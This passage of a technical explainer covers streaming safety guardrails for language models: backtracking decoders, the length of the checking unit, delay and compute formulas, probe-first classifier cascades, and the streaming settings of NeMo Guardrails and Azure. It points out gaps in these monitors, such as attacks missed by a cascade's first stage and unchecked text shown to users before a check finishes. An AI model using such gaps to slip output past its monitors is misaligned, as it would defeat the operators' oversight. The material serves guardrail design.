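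Each score is still within a factor of two of the truth and contains useful information about the previous digit, but the system can't use that information because it has already committed to the digit. Blocks of ten would recover most of the benefit, because the scores would steer the first nine digits of each block correctly and leave only the last to chance. About 71% of the digits would then be 1s.

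### A random walk that can delete text

Rohatgi and colleagues propose letting the system go back. Their algorithm, VGB, treats all possible prefixes as a tree and moves through it at random. At each move, it deletes the newest token or appends a token z, with probabilities proportional to these weights:

weight of deleting = V̂(prefix)

weight of appending z = p(z | x, prefix) · V̂(prefix, z)

V̂ is the overseer's estimate of the value function. If the estimates are exact, the weights for all possible next tokens add up to the prefix's score, so the system deletes as often as it appends. If a prefix scores 0.6 but the next-token weights add up to only 0.2, the system deletes with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. In the example with late feedback, it deletes 65% of the time after a 0 and 41% of the time after a 1, so the late information still has an effect.

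The main guarantee requires every prefix score to be within a constant factor of the true value, and the exact reward of each finished response to be available. Under these conditions, the distribution of finished responses gets arbitrarily close to the right one if the walk runs long enough. Errors in the prefix scores slow the walk but don't bias its final distribution, because the long-run share of each finished response depends only on its original probability and its reward.

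Backtracking slows generation. A walk that goes back about as often as forward needs roughly H² moves to advance H tokens. Ignoring constant factors, that is 10,000 moves for 100 tokens and a million for 1,000. The simplest version takes closer to H³ moves, because it may stop at an unfinished text and have to start again, but a known modification reduces this to about H².

The conditions are also hard to verify. A weaker guarantee holds even without the exact final reward, as long as scores are accurate on average over the responses the system should produce. Most of these responses then keep a reasonable share of their proper probability, but the overall distribution may still be wrong. Value functions usually learn from the original model's samples, and low average error on those samples is not enough, because the original model may rarely write the best openings and large errors there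 would barely affect the average.

### VGB and different block lengths

In the most informative experiment, Rohatgi and colleagues had a small language model complete strings of matching round and square brackets. They chose an unusual opening that the model alone completed correctly only 2.8% of the time. They compared VGB with two kinds of blockwise selection from 32 candidates. One kept the highest-scoring block, and the other drew a block at random in proportion to the scores. They measured variety by counting distinct correct answers.

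| Block length | Highest score: accuracy | Distinct correct answers | Random draw: accuracy | Distinct correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.6% | 1 | 54.6% | 129 |
| 2 | 93.6% | 2 | 59.6% | 130 |
| 4 | 92.4% | 25 | 64.5% | 140 |
| 8 | 89.9% | 70 | 69.3% | 132 |
| 16 | 58.4% | 130 | 58.0% | 137 |

With random draws, accuracy rose as blocks grew from one token to eight, which fits the idea that errors build up less when there are fewer choices. Accuracy fell at 16 tokens, almost the whole 17-token completion. The model alone succeeds 2.8% of the time, so 32 complete attempts would include a correct one only about 60% of the time, close to the 58% measured.

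VGB reached 93.2% with 137 distinct correct answers, and no block length matched it on both measures. It took 393 steps on average, compared with 544 for the methods in the table. A faster variant that changes direction less often took 78 steps and reached 96.4% with 120 distinct answers, but it reproduced the right distribution no better than ordinary tokenwise steering.

These results come from a single prompt, and the value function was trained on 10,000 completions of it. In a test that used 12 prompts and gave the system the exact final reward, VGB came closer to the right distribution than tokenwise steering on every prompt. But on two of them, writing complete answers until one was correct took fewer steps, and that method reproduces the distribution exactly. In another task, where the value function learned to recognise some mistakes only one position late, VGB found correct answers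 faster than tokenwise steering. None of the experiments used responses longer than 50 tokens, so they don't show whether VGB would be practical for a long answer.

### How far back to go

Botta and colleagues use a simpler rule, which needs no random walk. A checker reads the text after every token. If it rejects the prefix, the system deletes the last B tokens and replaces them with the model's most probable choices, up to a fixed number of times. In tests with matching brackets, the researchers first took unfinished strings that stopped just before a mistake the model had made. They deleted the last few tokens of each string and let the model continue from there:

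| Tokens deleted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.331 |
| 1 | 0.366 |
| 2 | 0.438 |
| 4 | 0.591 |
| 8 | 0.790 |

Deleting one token barely helped, probably because the model then continued from almost the same unusual prefix that had led to the mistake. Going back further let it restart from a more typical prefix. With a trained checker instead of forced deletions, accuracy reached 0.921 when the system could go back six tokens up to four times. On 10,000 new prompts, where mistakes were much rarer, going back four tokens up to four times reduced errors from 240 to 179.

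Longer deletions can make results worse. Botta and colleagues also had CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, write test cases for a short program. The share of requested cases that were both correct and distinct rose from 0.660 to 0.714 with four-token deletions, but fell to 0.622 with ten-token deletions. Allowing ten deletions instead of four didn't help either. Even with a perfect checker, the share reached only 0.719, so the model's own ability was probably the limit, and rewriting more text gave it more chances to err.

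### What a longer unit does to each error

When the checking unit is longer, each mistake wastes more text. A useful upper limit is the number of steps the model completes correctly half the time, m = ln 0.5 / ln p, where p is the probability that a single step is correct. Up to that length, the model writes on average at most twice the necessary text. The limit is just under two steps at a 30% error rate per step and 69 steps at 1%. This fits the VG-Search results, where stronger generators needed fewer checks.

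Longer units give a check fewer chances to flag harmless text. But a threshold based on each response's highest score can control that risk at any unit length, so false alarms alone are a weak reason to check less often. A better reason is that small pieces can be harder to judge. Amit and colleagues found that a model's confidence separated correct lines from incorrect ones better than it separated correct and incorrect single items, such as the numbers in a table.

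When an overseer steers, longer blocks reduce both the build-up of bias and the effect of late feedback, as long as the model can produce enough acceptable blocks to choose from. If it can't, the system can lengthen only the action unit, checking every token but deleting several when a check fails. The system must then hold back at least as much text as it may delete.

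## Delay and computing cost

Holding text back delays it for the user, and every check uses processor time. A design that reduces the delay can increase the processor time, and vice versa. If a guardrail checks each sentence while the model writes the next one, the user may hardly notice the delay, but the operator pays for every check. A single check after the last token needs less computing, but the user sees nothing until then.

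### How to estimate the delay

An operator can estimate the delay for a typical response in four steps:

1. Count the checks, K. A response of T tokens with a check every m tokens has about T/m.
2. Measure the time per check, D, on the real hardware under a realistic load.
3. Divide m by the model's speed, v tokens per second, to get the time the model needs to write the text between two checks.
4. Find out whether the model keeps writing during a check.

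If the model stops at every check (a blocking check), the whole of each check adds to the delay:

blocking delay = K · D

If the model keeps writing (a parallel check), a check adds delay only when it takes longer than the next stretch of text. The last check has no writing to overlap with, so it always counts in full:

parallel delay = (K − 1) · max(0, D − m/v) + D

Both formulas give how much later the end of the response arrives. Holding text back also delays the beginning. If the system checks all text before releasing it, the first text appears after m/v + D.

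### SentGuard's 36 milliseconds

In Yu and colleagues' work, the average response had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and a SentGuard check took 36 ms on average. Blocking checks therefore add 16 × 36 = 576 ms to this average response, however fast the model generates text. The last two columns of the table follow from the same figures and assume that the user sees only checked text.

| Tokens per second | Time to write ten tokens | Delay, blocking | Delay, parallel | Delay, one check at the end | First text, parallel | First text, one check at the end |
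|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 ms | 576 ms | 36 ms | 36 ms | 0.54 s | 8.04 s |
| 160 | 62.5 ms | 576 ms | 36 ms | 36 ms | 0.10 s | 1.04 s |
| 320 | 31.3 ms | 576 ms | 102.5 ms | 36 ms | 0.07 s | 0.54 s |

Parallel checks cause no more total delay than a single final check at speeds up to 160 tokens per second. The user's experience differs greatly, though, because the single check leaves the screen empty for eight seconds at 20 tokens per second.

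The parallel delay grows when the model writes chunks faster than SentGuard can check them. With ten tokens per chunk, that happens above 10/0.036, or about 278 tokens per second. At 320 tokens per second, SentGuard falls another 4.75 ms behind at each of the first 15 checks, and the formula gives 107 ms. The reported 102.5 ms fits an average chunk of about 10.1 tokens.

Yu and colleagues simulated these delays by replaying test responses at fixed speeds. They did not time a live service, where requests queue and some checks take much longer than average. Chunks also vary in length. A model that writes 160 tokens per second finishes a two-token chunk such as "However," in 12.5 ms, so the guardrail briefly falls behind. Because SentGuard rereads the whole prefix, it could catch up by skipping a boundary and judging two chunks at once.

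The more checks a response goes through, the more likely it is that at least one will be slow. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a production guardrail for agents, reports a median of 19 to 25 ms per call and a 90th percentile of 57 to 61 ms, excluding the network and the rest of the application. If slow calls were independent, 81% of responses with 16 checks would include at least one call from the slowest tenth, compared with 10% of responses with a single check. An operator should therefore include slow calls in the formula as well as average ones.

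That guardrail spends most of its time reading, since its verdict is a single token. Repeated reading also requires more computation. A guardrail that rereads everything after each of 16 ten-token chunks reads 10 + 20 + … + 160 = 1,360 response tokens, plus the prompt 16 times. If it stores its earlier computations, it reads the prompt and the 160 response tokens only once. Cunningham and colleagues relied on such storage to keep the computation for their exchange classifier manageable.

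### Checking every token

A guardrail that checks every token has only as long as the model takes to write one. Kavumba and colleagues express this as a ratio:

ρ = time per check / the model's time per token

A guardrail keeps up with generation if it takes less time to check each token than the model takes to produce it. If checking is slower, the guardrail falls further behind with each token, and if the system releases text immediately, the user sees more and more unchecked text. A guardrail that easily keeps up with a large, slow model may therefore be too slow for a small, fast one.

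Lenin and colleagues timed HaloGuard 2.0 on one NVIDIA H100 data-centre processor. One step took 22.2 ms for a single response and 23.7 ms for 64 responses at once. Dividing 23.7 by 64 gives their headline figure of 0.37 ms per token per stream, which measures each response's share of the machine's time. This figure is useful for working out how many processors to buy, but the delay is the full 23.7 ms that each of the 64 responses waits for its next score.

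HaloGuard 2.0 can therefore keep up with a model that generates up to 42 tokens per second. At 160 tokens per second, ρ is 3.8, and the parallel formula gives a delay of 2.8 seconds for a 160-token response. SentGuard has five times as many parameters, but its delay at that speed is 36 ms because it checks only about once every ten tokens. The two timings come from different set-ups, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

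HaloGuard 2.0 could be much faster. When it processes one response at a time, most of the 22.2 ms goes to starting operations on the processor rather than to calculation, and Lenin and colleagues had not applied a standard technique that reduces this overhead. Because the overhead takes up most of the time, the guardrail could probably read several tokens in one step in little more time than it takes to read one. It would still score every token, but the scores would arrive in small batches. Long responses don't slow it down much, since a step took 22.6 ms after 128 response tokens and 22.8 ms after 1,024.

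### Probes that reuse the model's own activations

A probe avoids most of this work because it reads hidden states that the protected model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues compare the arithmetic for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. A probe on all L layers, each with a hidden state of d numbers, needs about

2 · L · d = 2 · 46 · 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A check that needs only about 380,000 operations per token can run on every token, since running it less often would save very little computation. A separate guardrail with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many.

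Few operations do not guarantee a short delay, though. The developers of *PGuard* found that even a small guardrail built into the model could slow it down, mainly while the model read the prompt. A model reads all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, but PGuard's memory was updating one token at a time. The memory is a running average, in which each new state mixes the previous state s with the new token's evidence h:

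sₜ = (1 − a) · sₜ₋₁ + a · hₜ

Because this update is linear, the state after n tokens is a weighted sum of the starting state and the n pieces of evidence, so the processor can compute it for a whole chunk at once instead of in n steps. The developers also let the model continue without waiting for the scores to reach the rest of the system.

### Cascades

A cascade runs a cheap check on everything and a costly one only on what the cheap check flags. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, traces the idea to software that finds objects in images, where a fast first layer discards most of the negative examples. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) applies it to conversations, with a probe as the first filter and a language model as the second. If the cheap check costs c₁, the costly one c₂, and the share of exchanges that go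 on to the second stage is f, then

average cost per exchange = c₁ + f · c₂

In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first-stage classifier used a third as much compute as the second, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. The formula gives 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second stage on all traffic, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that total.

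The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. A factor of three came from the second-stage classifier, which was newer and better optimised, and the remaining factor of about 1.8 came from the cascade.

Because the first stage used most of the remaining computation, Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a probe. When the probe's score crosses a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. They tried this version on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

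| System | Share of traffic that the costly classifier reads | Compute (separate classifiers = 100) | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | No cascade | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | All | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade with a small classifier first | About 10% | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe first | About 5.5% | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The newest system used about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier, and testers found fewer high-risk vulnerabilities per query in it. Anthropic's original system added 23% to the compute needed to run the model. If the separate classifiers in the table use about as much compute as the original system, the newest system adds less than 1%.

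The 0.05% is the share of queries refused, not the share sent to the second stage. For each refusal, about 110 exchanges went to the more compute-intensive classifier. A cascade can therefore use a first check that flags far too many exchanges to decide by itself what to block.

The second stage can't recover an attack that the first stage misses. If the first stage flags 95% of attacks and the second confirms 95% of those, the cascade stops only about 90%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the threshold of their first cascade low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal tests. But a low threshold raises f, the share of exchanges that reach the second stage, and when the first stage uses almost no compute, f determines nearly all of the cascade's compute. In a test on collected exchanges about weapons, a probe-first cascade outperformed the small classifier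 alone with a hundredth of the compute, which is possible only if about 1% of exchanges reach that classifier. In production the team measured 5.5%, so the cascade can reduce compute at most 18-fold compared with running the classifier on every exchange.

A cascade also concentrates the delay on flagged exchanges. Even if the operator holds back doubtful text until the second check finishes, most users never wait for that check.

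### What early stopping saves

Stopping an unsafe response early saves the cost of writing the rest. Yu and colleagues measured how much of each unsafe response SentGuard had read at its first unsafe verdict, and how many tokens the model was spared on average:

| Test set | Share of the response read | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 26.69% | 64 |
| Safe-RLHF | 18.73% | 90 |
| StreamSafe | 9.00% | 164 |
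| XSTest | 7.15% | 253 |
| WildGuardTest | 4.67% | 451 |

The differences are largely due to response length. The figures imply that responses averaged fewer than 100 tokens on BeaverTails and more than 450 on WildGuardTest, so a verdict after about 20 tokens saves far more on WildGuardTest. In SentGuard's parallel design, the model writes part or all of the next chunk before the verdict arrives, which slightly reduces the saving.

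These savings rarely offset the compute that the guardrail uses. Even if it reads every token only once, a guardrail with 4 billion parameters adds about 4/70, or 5.7%, to the compute of a model with 70 billion. If stopping early avoids 91% of an unsafe response, as on StreamSafe, more than 6% of responses would have to be unsafe for the savings to match the added compute. In ordinary traffic the share is probably much lower. If it is 1%, early stopping saves less than 1% of the generated tokens. The saving is a better reason to add a guardrail where attacks are common, or to prefer early checks once the operator has already decided to run one.

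### Streaming settings in deployed products

Commercial products let operators set the checking unit and decide whether to show text before or after the check. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding checks to language-model applications, divides a response into fixed-length blocks. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* describes three main settings:

- `chunk_size` is the number of new tokens per check, 200 by default.
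- `context_size` is the number of earlier tokens that the guardrail rereads with each block, 50 by default.
- `stream_first` determines whether the user receives a block before the check. By default, it is on.

The documentation suggests one configuration for low latency and another for safety. The table applies them to a response of 1,000 tokens.

| Configuration | New tokens per check | Earlier tokens reread | Checks | Tokens the guardrail reads | Tokens of a blocked chunk that the user sees |
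|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 200 | 50 | 5 | 1,200 | Up to 200 |
| Low latency | 50 | 20 | 20 | 1,380 | Up to 50 |
| Safety first | 300 | 75 | 4 | 1,225 | None |

With the default settings, a failed check stops the stream and sends an error message, but the user has already received the text. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer*, a guide for developers, leaves the application to deal with text already sent. The safety-first configuration keeps rejected text from reaching the user, but a model that writes 40 tokens per second needs 7.5 seconds to fill the first block, and the check adds to that delay.

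The guide recommends blocks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, such as detecting unsupported claims, and blocks of 128 tokens for lower latency. It warns that smaller blocks may miss violations that span several blocks. Rereading 50 tokens helps when a sentence crosses a block boundary, but not when the parts of a violation are further apart.

Microsoft offers a similar choice for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud service. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, the default mode buffers text, checks it and releases it in chunks. If a chunk fails, the user sees only the earlier chunks. The other mode, Asynchronous Filter, sends every token immediately while the check runs. Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of a violation, or roughly 250 tokens in English.

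In an example from the documentation, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the filter stops the stream because the output reproduces protected material. The flagged text runs from character 65 to character 1,056, and the service had already sent all of it. Microsoft advises applications that use this mode to remove such text from the screen or show a safety message. The customer also pays for the tokens generated before the block.

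In this mode, the service regularly reports a `check_offset`, the position up to which it has checked the text. An application could create its own buffer by displaying text only up to that position. It could instead show the unchecked part in grey, although the user could still read it.

By default, Microsoft and AWS Bedrock check text before showing it to users, while NeMo Guardrails shows it first and checks it afterward. An operator who moves an application to NeMo Guardrails from one of the other two and keeps the default settings could therefore start showing users unchecked text without having decided to.
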